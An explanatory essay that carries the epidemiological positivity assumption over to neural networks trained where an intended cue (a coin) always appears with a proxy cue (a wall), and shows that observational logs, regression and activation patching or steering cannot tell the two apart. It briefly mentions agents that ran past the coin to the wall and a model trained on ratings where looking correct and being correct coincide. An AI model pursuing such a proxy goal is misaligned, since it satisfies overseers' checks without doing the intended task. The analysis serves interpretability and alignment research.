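# Positivity violations and perfectly correlated training cues: what editing a network's activations can and cannot identify

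## The positivity assumption, and a network whose two cues never separate

Epidemiologists and other researchers assume positivity, or overlap, when they estimate a treatment's effect from records of what people happened to receive. Positivity holds when every kind of person in the population has a non-zero chance of receiving each treatment being compared. If doctors always give a drug to one kind of patient, the records contain no untreated patients of that kind, so any estimate of the drug's effect on such patients has to come from an assumption. Epidemiologists call this a positivity violation.

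Engineers who train neural networks can run into the same gap. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the picture on a game screen, into an output, such as the next move, through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts that arithmetic until the outputs on a large set of examples are good. Sometimes a feature that the designers want the network to respond to (the intended cue) appears in the training examples only alongside another feature (the proxy cue), so no example shows how the network responds to one cue alone. Researchers can, however, stop the network's computation partway, change the numbers inside and let it run on, which no epidemiologist can do to a patient. Whether such edits can replace the missing examples depends on exactly what information is lost when positivity fails, and the medical literature explains that most clearly.

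### Potential outcomes and the three assumptions

Two treatments can reopen a blocked artery in the brain after a stroke: thrombolysis, a drug that dissolves the clot, and thrombectomy, in which a doctor pulls it out through a catheter. Suppose a researcher has the records of a few thousand patients and wants to know which treatment leaves them in better condition after 90 days. Every patient has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, but only one occurs. For that reason, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, described estimating causal effects as a missing data problem.

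A is 1 for a patient who received thrombolysis and 0 for one who received thrombectomy. Y is the recorded outcome, and Y¹ and Y⁰ are the potential outcomes under thrombolysis and thrombectomy. The estimand, or the quantity to be estimated, is the average treatment effect E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰]. This is the mean outcome if everyone in the population had thrombolysis, minus the mean outcome if everyone had thrombectomy.

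Comparing the two groups of patients directly would be misleading, because patients who reach hospital early get thrombolysis more often and also have less brain damage when treatment begins. Time since the stroke, written L here, is a confounder because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. To adjust for it, researchers make three assumptions, which *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) explains for stroke research.

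- Consistency: a patient's outcome on record is that patient's potential outcome under the treatment actually received. In symbols, Y = Yᵃ whenever A = a.
- Exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same value of L, those who received one treatment are comparable with those who received the other. Given L, the potential outcomes are independent of A.
- Positivity: at every value of L that occurs in the population, each treatment has a real chance of occurring. In symbols, Pr(A = a | L = l) ≥ ε > 0 for each treatment a and for every l with Pr(L = l) > 0, where ε is some fixed small number.

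Comparing thrombolysis with thrombectomy can violate positivity. Churilov and colleagues note that current guidelines generally exclude thrombolysis more than 24 hours after a stroke. The records may therefore include many patients who had thrombectomy at 30 hours and none who had thrombolysis then. A researcher who still adjusts the comparison for time is, in their phrase, "extrapolating into emptiness".

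A short derivation shows where the argument breaks. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, and Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, both set it out in the same three lines:

E[Yᵃ] = Σₗ E[Yᵃ | L = l] · Pr(L = l)

= Σₗ E[Yᵃ | A = a, L = l] · Pr(L = l)

= Σₗ E[Y | A = a, L = l] · Pr(L = l)

The top line splits the population into strata, one for each value of L, and averages over them. The middle line replaces the average over all patients in a stratum with the average over those who received treatment a. Exchangeability justifies this step, and positivity guarantees that such patients exist. The bottom line uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the observed outcome. Enough records would supply every quantity in the bottom line, so the assumptions and the records together determine the answer uniquely.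 Statisticians then say that the estimand is identified.

When l is "more than 24 hours" and a is thrombolysis, E[Y | A = 1, L = l] is the mean of an empty group, so both it and the sum are undefined. Chatton and colleagues add that an empty group does no harm where Pr(L = l) = 0, because that stratum carries no weight in the population. Inverse probability weighting, the other standard method, has the same problem. It divides each patient's outcome by the probability of the treatment that the patient received, so the formula divides by zero where that probability is zero.

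The condition is older than its current name. In 1983 Rosenbaum and Rubin required 0 < pr(z = 1 | v) < 1 for all v, where z is the treatment and v the covariates. This was one half of a property they called strong ignorability, and the other half was exchangeability. Their earlier version, a 1981 technical report with the same title, defined strong ignorability by exchangeability alone. The requirement appeared there only in a theorem, as the condition that at least one patient in each group receive each treatment. By 2008 the condition was called positivity, and Cole and Hernán's *Constructing Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models* listed it alongside consistency and exchangeability. Westreich and Cole's 2010 commentary, "Positivity in practice", distinguished two kinds of violation that call for different responses.

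### One empty cell, two possible causes

A deterministic violation is a failure of positivity in the population. Zivich and colleagues give the example of a study of how pregnancy affects heart disease across all residents of the United States. Many residents cannot become pregnant, so one of their two potential outcomes could never occur. A stochastic violation is a failure in the sample. The combination could occur, but nobody with it happened to enter the study. Churilov and colleagues imagine a stroke study in which no patient between 70 and 73 had a thrombectomy, although younger and older patients did.

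Some cases fall between these. Doctors should never give penicillin to a patient with a known allergy, but occasionally one does so by mistake. The probability is above zero, yet Zivich and colleagues still regard the violation as structural. Their definition allows for this because it counts any probability below a threshold ε as a violation.

A researcher cannot tell from the data which kind of violation produced a gap. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sample, reproduced here with their two yes-or-no covariates renamed L₁ and L₂. The entries are numbers of people.

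| Covariates | Treated, Y = 1 | Treated, Y = 0 | Untreated, Y = 1 | Untreated, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ = 1, L₂ = 1 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0 | 9 | 29 | 11 | 15 |
| L₁ = 0, L₂ = 1 | 15 | 60 | 11 | 14 |
| L₁ = 0, L₂ = 0 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All 15 people in the bottom row received the treatment. If people in the population with L₁ = 0 and L₂ = 0 cannot go untreated, the violation is deterministic. If, say, one such person in a hundred goes untreated, the violation is stochastic. The table is consistent with both possibilities, so telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the data about how people come to be treated.

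In the stochastic case, an empty cell is the likely result, although Zivich and colleagues describe the researcher as "unlucky". If each person has a 1% chance of going untreated, all 15 people in the row will be treated about 86% of the time (0.99 to the power 15). The researcher would need about 300 people in that row for a 95% chance of finding even one untreated person, or close to 5,000 in the whole sample if the row keeps its present share. That is expensive but possible. In the deterministic case, the cell would stay empty even with a sample of five million.

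Zivich and colleagues therefore propose that deterministic positivity affects whether the data could ever determine the answer, while stochastic positivity affects whether a particular sample can give a usable estimate. A combination that never occurs in the population cannot appear in a sample, but one that does occur may still be missing from it. The distinction disappears when the study includes the entire population of interest, because there is then no sampling.

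Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, observes that random gaps are the only breach of the three assumptions that a researcher can verify from data. The data can show that a gap exists, but in social research its cause is often obscure. Oakes, Messer and Mason (2010), in *Messer et al. Respond to "Positivity in Practice"*, describe a trial that assigns treatment by tossing a two-headed coin, and argue that social rules can work in the same way. Children from wealthy households are not eligible for Head Start, an American preschool programme, so data on them may be no help in evaluating it. A few exceptions to such a rule would not necessarily solve the problem. Rich people who choose to live in poor areas, for example, differ from most rich people and so do not represent them well.

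### The coin and the wall

The same reasoning applies to a network with two cues that always occur together. For example, engineers might train an agent to play a video game in which a character runs from left to right through a level and earns a reward for touching a coin. The agent is a network that sees the screen and chooses the character's moves. It trains on thousands of levels, and in every one the coin is beside the wall at the right-hand end. The designers want the agent to go for the coin, so the coin is the intended cue, C, and the wall is the proxy cue, W.

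An agent that had learned to run to the right-hand wall would collect exactly as many coins on these levels as one that had learned to look for coins, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. To distinguish them, we could use a separating case, an input in which the two cues disagree, such as a level with the coin half-way along. Researchers who moved the coin in a game of this kind found agents that ran past it to the wall.

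For simplicity, suppose the coin and the wall always come into view together, so each frame of the game shows both or neither. The two settings correspond as follows.

| Stroke patients | Coin game |
|---|---|
| Unit: one patient | One frame of the game |
| Treatment A: thrombolysis or thrombectomy | C: whether the coin is in view |
| Covariate L: time since the stroke | W: whether the right-hand wall is in view |
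| Outcome Y: condition after 90 days | The agent's behaviour in that frame |
| Population: all patients of the kind under study | All frames that the level-building program can produce |
| Empty cells: thrombolysis after 24 hours | Coin without wall, and wall without coin |

Either cue can be the treatment. To measure how the wall affects the agent's behaviour, a researcher holds the coin fixed and finds the same cells empty.

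Only two of the four combinations of coin and wall occur in training. These two make up the support of the training data, the set of combinations with non-zero probability. The probability of a coin is 1 among frames with the wall in view and 0 among frames without it, so positivity fails in the only two strata. A perfect correlation is therefore the extreme case of a positivity violation. In the invented sample above, positivity fails in one stratum of four, and a researcher could still learn about 231 of the 246 people. The stroke researcher can leave out the late arrivals and study those who came in time. In the coin game, no stratum is left to study. Zivich and colleagues point out that substitute estimands also need at least one stratum in which positivity holds. Without one, the data identify only the "natural course", the average outcome under the treatments as they were actually distributed.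 For the agent, this is its average behaviour on levels like those it trained on, which the designers already knew.

The violation is also deterministic, because a rule in the level-building program puts the coin by the wall. Generating more levels only produces more that follow the rule. If a bug had misplaced the coin in a few levels, we would need to treat those levels with the caution that Oakes and colleagues urge about social exceptions, since whatever moved the coin might also have changed other things on the screen.

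Positivity fails for this network, but consistency and exchangeability are easier to satisfy than they are with patients. Once training stops, the same frame always produces the same output (or the same set of probabilities, if the agent picks its moves at random), so consistency is close to automatic. Epidemiologists mostly have to take exchangeability on trust, but here the designers wrote the program that lays out the levels, so they can check that the terrain and the enemies vary independently of the coin once the wall is accounted for.

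The one way to escape that conclusion is to assume that the wall does not influence the agent. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* explains that epidemiologists need positivity only for the covariates they have to adjust for. If the wall has no influence, it is not a confounder, and a plain comparison of frames with and without the coin gives the coin's effect. But whether the wall influences the agent is what the designers want to find out. Assuming that it does not is extrapolation, because the answer about combinations outside the support would come from the assumption and not from data.

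### Activations, patching and steering

A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so one potential outcome always goes unobserved, but an engineer can run a network on the same frame with the coin painted in and again with it painted out. This afternoon's work is the obvious remedy in the coin game.

Elsewhere, an input that separates the two cues may be hard to find. Suppose a network learned to answer questions from human ratings, and in every rated example the correct answer was also the one that looked correct to the rater. To build a case where the two differ, someone must be able to spot the rater's mistake. In other settings, the designers may not know what the proxy is, or the only inputs they can construct may look so artificial that the network's response to them is little guide to its ordinary behaviour. If nobody can separate the cues in the input,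 it is natural to try to separate them inside the network.

A network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for an input x is that layer's activation, h(x). The remaining layers, which we call F, turn the activation into the output, F(h(x)). An activation edit is any change a researcher makes to h(x) before F runs.

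Activation patching takes the replacement numbers from another input. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the procedure with a base input and a source input. The researcher runs the network on the source input and saves the activation at a chosen layer. She then runs the network on the base input, replaces the activation at that layer with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. The change in the output measures the effect of whatever that layer encodes differently for the two inputs. The researcher can replace the activation of a whole layer or only part of it, down to the single number for one neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also covers patches to a subspace, a chosen set of directions in activation space that need not line up with individual neurons.

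In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector v to the activations h(x), so the output becomes F(h(x) + v). This vector is often the average activation over inputs that have some feature minus the average over inputs that lack it.

In causal inference terms, an activation is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) therefore treats patching as a measurement of a natural indirect effect, the part of an effect that passes through a mediator. Chatton and colleagues explain that when a study sets a mediator to a chosen value m, positivity also requires people with each treatment and each set of covariates to have some chance of showing that value, so Pr(M = m | A = a, L = l) must be above zero.

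Chatton and colleagues found positivity violations in their own data on 6,224 university students. They studied whether childhood exposure to violence leads to violence in dating, with religious involvement as the mediator. They found no violation for the exposure itself, but when they set religious involvement to its highest level for everyone, 14 subgroups had too few students at that level to meet their threshold. One subgroup was 57 students who had experienced violence as children and whose parents' education fell within certain ranges; 2% of them were highly religious, against a threshold of 2.1%. The researchers judged that this gap was due to chance, since nothing about parents' schooling makes strong religious involvement impossible.

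In a network the corresponding probability is usually exactly zero. Each input produces one activation at each layer, so the base input never produces another input's activation without an edit. An epidemiologist would have no data on such a case. The network researcher can insert the activation anyway, and F returns an output because F is arithmetic and accepts any list of numbers of the right length. She measures the result of the edit directly, so she needs no assumption about missing cases.

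Interpreting the result is harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims about networks, lists several that patching studies need but often leave unstated. One is that the components under study account for every causal path to the output. Another is that the patch does not activate circuits that are normally dormant.

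The empty cells in the coin game also limit patching. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. The ideal pair here would be two frames that differ only in the coin, and one of them would be a separating case. The training levels have no such frames, because the coin and the wall always change together. Steering has the same limit. The recipe subtracts the average activation for frames with neither cue from the average for frames with both, which gives a single vector for the two cues, the joint direction. The subtraction doesn't split that vector into a part for the coin and a part for the wall.

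## The proof that data cannot separate two cues that always coincide

Suppose a researcher has only a complete log of the agent's behaviour on its training levels. She can't edit the network or remove the coin from a frame. She wants to know the coin's average effect on one action, such as jumping, and she adjusts for the wall as an epidemiologist would adjust for time since a stroke.

Let A be 1 when the coin is in view, L be 1 when the wall is in view and Y be 1 when the agent jumps. Half of all frames show both cues and half show neither, so A always equals L and Pr(L = 1) = 0.5. The agent jumps in 90% of the frames with both cues and in 10% of the frames with neither.

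### The missing half of the adjustment formula

With only two values of L, the adjustment formula has two terms. For E[Y¹], the rate at which the agent would jump if every frame showed the coin, the derivation runs:

E[Y¹] = 0.5 · E[Y¹ | L = 1] + 0.5 · E[Y¹ | L = 0]

= 0.5 · E[Y¹ | A = 1, L = 1] + 0.5 · E[Y¹ | A = 1, L = 0]

= 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · (undefined)

The top line averages over two halves of the population, so it holds whatever the agent has learned. The middle line needs positivity and fails here because no frame shows the coin without the wall, so E[Y¹ | A = 1, L = 0] is the mean of an empty group. The calculation of E[Y⁰] fails at the same step in the other stratum, because no frame shows the wall without the coin.

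Exchangeability can't make up for the missing frames. It holds automatically in this population, because A never varies among frames with the same value of L, and a constant is independent of everything. But that same lack of variation means neither stratum contains any frames that could stand in for the missing ones.

She could restore positivity by not adjusting for the wall. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes the general trade-off that adding covariates may control confounding better but make positivity harder to satisfy. In the coin game, the unadjusted comparison gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and calling that the coin's effect again assumes that the wall has no influence.

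### An interval no narrower than with no assumptions

Write q for the jump rate the agent would have with the coin in view and no wall, and r for its rate with the wall and no coin. The log contains neither number. Putting them into the top line of the derivation gives

E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰] = (0.45 + 0.5q) − (0.05 + 0.5r) = 0.4 + 0.5(q − r).

Since q and r are rates, each can be anything from 0 to 1. The following agents would all produce the same log.

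| What the agent responds to | q: coin, no wall | r: wall, no coin | Average effect of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The wall only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both cues together, neither alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Either cue | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Always jumps at a lone coin, never at a lone wall | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Never jumps at a lone coin, always at a lone wall | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

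This table is already a proof that the coin's effect is not identifiable. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) restates Judea Pearl's standard definition, under which a quantity is identifiable within a class of models if any two models in the class that agree on the observed distribution also agree on the quantity. The table has several pairs of agents with identical logs and different coin effects, and one such pair is enough.

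The researcher would get the same interval, −0.1 to 0.9, if she gave up on adjustment. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out how much data can reveal about an average effect when the analyst assumes nothing about how units come to be treated. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains the method. The analyst splits each potential outcome's mean into a part for treated units and a part for untreated units. The treated outcome of the untreated and the untreated outcome of the treated are unobserved, so she sets each to its lowest and highest possible values and records the resulting range for the average effect.

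In the coin game, the frames without the coin are exactly the frames without the wall, so Manski's two unknowns are q and r. His lower bound is 0.45 − (0.05 + 0.5) = −0.1 and his upper bound is (0.45 + 0.5) − 0.05 = 0.9. Adjusting for the wall does not narrow these bounds. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes that for any outcome between 0 and 1, this interval has width 1 and always contains zero. Without the log, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the log halves the range, but it could never show that the coin matters.

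Adjustment can still greatly narrow the range of possible effects when positivity fails in only part of the population. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) fills in extreme values only where overlap fails, so the width of the interval depends on how many units are there. In Zivich and colleagues' invented sample of 246 people, only the untreated mean for the 15 people in the bottom row is missing. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 puts the average effect between −0.16 and −0.10, ignoring sampling error.

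A longer log would not help. With 10,000 frames the researcher already knows the rates 0.9 and 0.1 to within about a percentage point. More frames would locate the ends of the interval more precisely, but its width would still be 1. Any given log is also equally probable under the coin-only and wall-only agents, so someone who began by thinking the two agents equally likely should still think so after ten million frames.

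Researchers can sometimes learn a treatment's effect even when a covariate completely determines who gets the treatment. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores 80 or more in an exam. Students who scored 79 and students who scored 80 are nearly alike, so a jump in later earnings at 80 is probably due to the scholarship. This design is called regression discontinuity, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats it as causal inference with no overlap. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* proves that, under mild assumptions about the distributions, such a design can identify the average effect for the whole population. The comparison at 80 works because exam scores take many values and their own influence on earnings presumably changes smoothly there. It does not work for the wall and the coin, because the wall has only two values and appears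 at the same moment as the coin, so there is no smooth change to compare a jump against.

### Two coefficients and one equation

A researcher who fits a regression may not notice the problem, because software often returns an answer anyway. Take the model

Y = β₀ + β_A · A + β_L · L.

The frames with neither cue fix β₀ at 0.1, and the frames with both cues fix β₀ + β_A + β_L at 0.9, so β_A + β_L = 0.8. The log gives no other equation, so the values (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (2, −1.2) for (β_A, β_L) all fit every frame equally well. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity.

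Some programs drop one of the two variables and assign the whole 0.8 to the other. Others choose the pair of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. That pair is 0.4 and 0.4, with a sum of squares of 0.32, compared with 0.64 for 0.8 and 0. The equal split comes from the fitting rule and is not evidence that each cue contributes half. If the researcher records the wall as 0 or 10 (its height in blocks, perhaps) instead of 0 or 1, the same rule gives the coin a coefficient of about 0.008 and the wall a coefficient of about 0.079, which amounts to 0.79 for a wall ten blocks high. The predictions for every frame stay the same, but the coin's supposed effect falls from 0.4 to nearly zero.

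Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks, reaches a solution that depends on where the coefficients start. In this model the two coefficients always receive identical updates, because A and L are identical, so the gap between them never changes. If both start at 0, they end at 0.4 and 0.4. If β_A starts at 0.5 and β_L at 0, they end at 0.65 and 0.15. Any trained agent will likewise respond in some way to a lone coin, and its starting point and training procedure determine how, because no training frame includes a lone coin.

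The regression assumes that the two cues' effects add, which we can't check from the log. Under that assumption, q = 0.1 + β_A and r = 0.9 − β_A, so the two missing rates must sum to 1. Both must also lie between 0 and 1, which limits β_A to between −0.1 and 0.9. This is the same interval as before, so even this strong assumption about how the cues combine does not narrow it.

Zivich and colleagues treat such model restrictions as outside information that the analyst adds to the data and must assume is correct. Their own sample has more data to support a restriction, because three of its rows show how each covariate relates to treatment. A model without interactions can use those rows to estimate how likely treatment is in the fourth, which has no untreated people. Even so, the estimate can depend on the fitting rule. They also tried a random forest, which groups similar people into "leaves".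 With at least 10 people per leaf, it gave probabilities close to those of the simple model. With a minimum of five, the division by zero could return.

### What a few separating cases buy

Now suppose the level-building program sometimes moves the coin, so that 1% of frames show only one cue, half of them the coin and half the wall. All four cells then have nonzero probability, so every term in the adjustment formula is defined and the effect is identified, though it is still hard to estimate precisely.

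For example, a log might contain 10,000 frames from an agent that responds only to the wall: 4,950 with both cues, 4,950 with neither, 50 with only the coin and 50 with only the wall. The agent's jump rate is 0.9 with the wall and 0.1 without it, so the variance of Y is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in every cell.

Among the 5,000 frames with the wall, the researcher subtracts the jump rate in the 50 frames without the coin from the rate in the 4,950 with it. The variance of this difference is 0.09/4,950 + 0.09/50 = 0.00182, 99% of which comes from the 50 frames. The frames without the wall give a second difference with the same variance. Averaging the two differences reduces the variance to 0.00091, so the standard error is 0.030. The 95% interval extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate, easily distinguishing this agent, whose true coin effect is 0, from a coin-only agent with an effect of 0.8.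 Without the 100 frames in which only one cue appears, no number of other frames could distinguish the two agents.

If a share δ of n frames separates the cues, the same calculation gives a variance of 0.09 / (n · δ · (1 − δ)). When δ is small, this is roughly 0.09 / (nδ), so halving δ roughly doubles the variance.

| Share of frames that separate the cues | Separating frames in 10,000 | Standard error of the coin's effect | Evenly balanced frames that would give the same precision |
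|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.006 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.010 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.030 | about 400 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.095 | about 40 |
| 0% | 0 | none: the effect is not identified | none |

With 1% separation, the researcher would need about 250,000 frames to match the precision of 10,000 balanced ones. The 0.1% row is only a rough guide because each sparse cell has five frames. All the rows treat frames as independent, but consecutive frames from one level are not, so the true standard errors would be larger.

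A better estimator would not avoid this problem. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) explains that three modern estimation methods share the semiparametric efficiency bound, which is the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. It shows that the bound depends on the outcome's variance divided by the probability of treatment, but notes that probabilities near zero need not make the bound infinite, because the units that have them may be rare. Such units are not rare in the coin game, since one of the two treatments has a probability of δ in every stratum.

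The outcome's variance matters as much as the probability. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) notes that extreme weights add to the bound in proportion to that variance. If an agent always jumped when it saw the wall and never otherwise, the variance would be zero. A researcher who knew beforehand that the agent was this consistent could learn how it responds from one frame of each kind that separates the cues.

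Capping large weights, a common safeguard, can bias the estimate here. Inverse probability weighting would give each separating frame a weight of 100. *Three Routes to One Answer* keeps estimated probabilities between 0.025 and 0.975, which caps the weights at 40. In its own data of 1,566 observations, every probability was already between 0.044 and 0.759, so the cap changed nothing. In the coin log, the cap would underweight the separating frames. For the agent that responds only to the wall, a weighted average with capped weights would put the coin's effect at about 0.35, when the true effect is 0.

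### Causal graphs and a formula for an impossible event

Adjusting for a covariate is one way to get causal effects from observed data. A more general approach begins with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for turning a statement about interventions, such as "the chance of y if we set X to x", into a statement about observed probabilities. Algorithms built on these rules take a graph and either return a formula for the effect or report that none exists.

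The guarantees for identification algorithms usually assume that every combination of observed values has nonzero probability. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) showed that the algorithms can give wrong answers without this assumption. In the paper's example, two treatments X₁ and X₂ both copy the same hidden fair coin toss, so they are always equal. X₁ influences an outcome Y₁, X₂ influences an outcome Y₂, and a second hidden toss influences both outcomes. The standard method classifies the joint effect of X₁ and X₂ as identifiable and returns the formula P(y₁ | x₁, x₂) · P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂).

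Kivva and colleagues then built two models of this graph. In both, Y₁ and Y₂ are noisy copies of the second hidden toss. In one model, setting X₂ to 1 reverses Y₂, and in the other, setting X₁ to 1 reverses Y₁. They chose the noise so that both models produce the same observed data. The outcomes match with probability 5/9 when both treatments are 0 and 4/9 when both are 1.

If an experimenter sets X₁ to 0 and X₂ to 1, the outcomes match with probability 4/9 in the first model and 5/9 in the second. (The paper gives 4/9 and 5/9 as the probabilities that both outcomes are 0. Those probabilities are 2/9 and 5/18, but the conclusion still holds.) Whether X₁ or X₂ does the reversing is the same question as whether the agent responds to the coin or the wall. The returned formula can't determine which, because it conditions on X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, an event with probability zero.

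*On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) identifies a faulty step in derivations with the do-calculus, which often go from P₁ · Q = P₂ · Q to P₁ = P₂ by cancelling Q. When Q is zero, the first equation holds for any P₁ and P₂, so it doesn't show that they are equal.

Most problems don't require every combination to be possible. Chen and Darwiche show that positivity as defined for the stroke records is enough for adjustment. *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) attaches a separate condition to each rule of the do-calculus and shows that two formulas for the same effect can have different conditions. If adjusting for either of two covariates would be enough, positivity may fail for one and hold for the other, and a medical study could then adjust for the second. In the coin game, the obvious alternative to the wall is the character's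 position in the level, but position also fully determines whether the coin is in view, so positivity fails for it too.

Hwang and colleagues also study the front-door formula, which uses a mediator instead of a covariate. It requires that any mediator value the treatment can produce also occur without the treatment. An activation that registers the coin fails this requirement because the values it takes in frames with the coin never occur in frames without it.

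Knowing the rule that links the cues doesn't help either. Chen and Darwiche found that some unidentifiable effects become identifiable once the analyst knows that one variable is a function of others, as the legal driving age is a function of the country. But the coin-only and wall-only agents play on levels that obey the same rule, so the analyst can't use it to tell them apart. For graphs in general, researchers have found conditions on the probabilities that are sufficient for identifying effects, and *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) lists finding necessary ones as an open problem.

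### A violation that shows up as lost rank

The researcher has so far been able to see both cues in her log. If the confounder is hidden, she can't even count the empty cells. Virk, Mazaheri and Wu (2026), in *The Spectral Structure of Latent Treatment Effects*, study a case in which the confounder U is a hidden class with k possible values, and the analyst sees only two sets of noisy proxies for it, Z and X. Here "proxy" has its statistical meaning, a measurement that stands in for something unseen. For each treatment t, she can compute a matrix of average products, M_t = E[Z Xᵀ | T = t]. Under their assumptions it factorises as

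M_t = A_t · D_t · Bᵀ.

A_t and B contain the average proxy readings for each class. D_t is a diagonal matrix whose entries are each class's share of the units with treatment t. If some class never receives that treatment, its entry in D_t is zero, so the rank of M_t (its number of linearly independent rows) is less than k. The analyst can compute this rank even though nobody can observe the violation directly.

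The coin game gives the smallest case. Suppose the log records the coin but not the wall, so U is the wall and k = 2. Two crude detectors register the wall and make their errors independently. One fires in 90% of frames with the wall and 20% of frames without it, and the other fires in 80% and 10%. Let each proxy set contain one detector and the constant 1. For frames with the coin, the matrix is then

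| | Constant | First detector |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.90 |
| Second detector | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The matrix's determinant is 0.72 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0, so its rank is 1 instead of 2. The wall is always present in these frames, so the two detectors fire together only as often as they would by chance. If 30% of the frames with the coin had no wall, the determinant would be about 0.10 and the rank would be 2.

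The theorem concerns exact averages over a whole population, which a finite log can only estimate. With 1% separation, the determinant is about 0.005. Its sampling error in a log with 5,000 coin frames would be about 0.002, so rare separation is only just distinguishable from a violation. With 0.1% separation, the determinant falls to 0.0005, and the researcher could not tell it from zero. Virk and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data in which every class had a 30% to 70% chance of treatment, so their experiments do not show how well the rank check works when positivity fails. Even if the check finds a violation, their method cannot recover the effect in each class, because it requires every class to have some chance of receiving each treatment.

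## What an activation edit measures, and what it leaves undetermined

Suppose the researcher now has the network as well as the log. She can edit the activation for any frame and run the remaining layers, so she can measure what an edit does even though positivity fails.

### The effect of an edit on the output

If e(h(x)) is the activation after the edit, the edit's effect on frame x is

F(e(h(x))) − F(h(x)).

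A researcher can run the network on the same frame with and without the edit, so she observes both potential outcomes. She also chooses which run gets the edit, so no confounder affects that choice.

Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this is possible because a network is a complete causal graph, meaning that its arithmetic fully accounts for how any input becomes an output. In his example, patching one component's activation from "The managers" into a language model's run on "The manager" moves the predicted next word from "is" towards "are".

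The measurement is exact, but it applies to one frame with the rest of the activation left in place. Mueller warns that single edits can therefore miss causes. Suppose the downstream layers output the larger of two numbers and a frame produces (2, 2). Setting only one number to 0 leaves the output at 2, so neither number appears to matter. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each of two causes would have been enough alone. Here the researcher can address it by trying more edits, since each takes only one run of the downstream layers.

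More edits will not tell her which cue she has changed.

### Three encoders that no edit can tell apart

In a simplified coin game, the edited activation consists of two numbers, a and b. It is (0, 0) in frames with neither the coin nor the wall and (2, 2) in frames with both. The downstream layers use only the first number, so their output is F(a, b) = a, and the agent jumps when this output is above 1. A researcher discovers this rule with a few edits, so she knows that a controls the jump. She also wants to know whether the encoder, meaning the layers before the edited activation, computes a from the coin or the wall.

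At least three encoders fit what she has seen:

- In encoder 1, a coin in view adds 2 to the first number and a wall in view adds 2 to the second.
- In encoder 2, the wall adds 2 to the first number and the coin adds 2 to the second.
- In encoder 3, both numbers are 2 when the coin and the wall are both in view, and 0 otherwise.

| | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Encoder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation with neither cue | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
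| Activation with both cues | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Activation with the coin only | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Activation with the wall only | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output after setting the first number to 0 in a frame with both cues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame that would produce the edited activation, (0, 2) | Wall only | Coin only | None |
| Change in output if the coin left a frame with both cues | −2 | 0 | −2 |
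| Change in output if the wall left a frame with both cues | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The training frames cover only the top two rows, where the encoders agree. When the researcher takes a frame with both cues and patches the first number to 0, the output falls from 2 to 0 and the agent doesn't jump. With encoder 1, this edit changes the activation exactly as removing the coin would, and with encoder 2, it changes the activation as removing the wall would. With encoder 3, the edited activation matches no frame, because that encoder always produces two equal numbers.

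Every other edit has the same problem. Whatever the researcher tries, she starts from activations that training frames produce, changes or combines them, and runs F. If two encoders h and h′ agree on the training frames x₁, …, xₙ, then for every edit e

F(e(h(x₁), …, h(xₙ))) = F(e(h′(x₁), …, h′(xₙ))).

Every patch, steering vector and sequence of edits therefore gives the same result with all three encoders. But the effect of removing the coin depends on the activation for a frame with only the wall, and no training frame shows the wall without the coin. This effect differs between the networks even though the evidence is the same, so by Pearl's definition the evidence does not identify it.

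Edits also do little to narrow the range of possible answers. Based on the log alone, q, the agent's jump rate at a coin without a wall, could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Edits could narrow that range only by showing that F never returns certain outputs, whatever the activation. In this example F can return either a jump or no jump, so q could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

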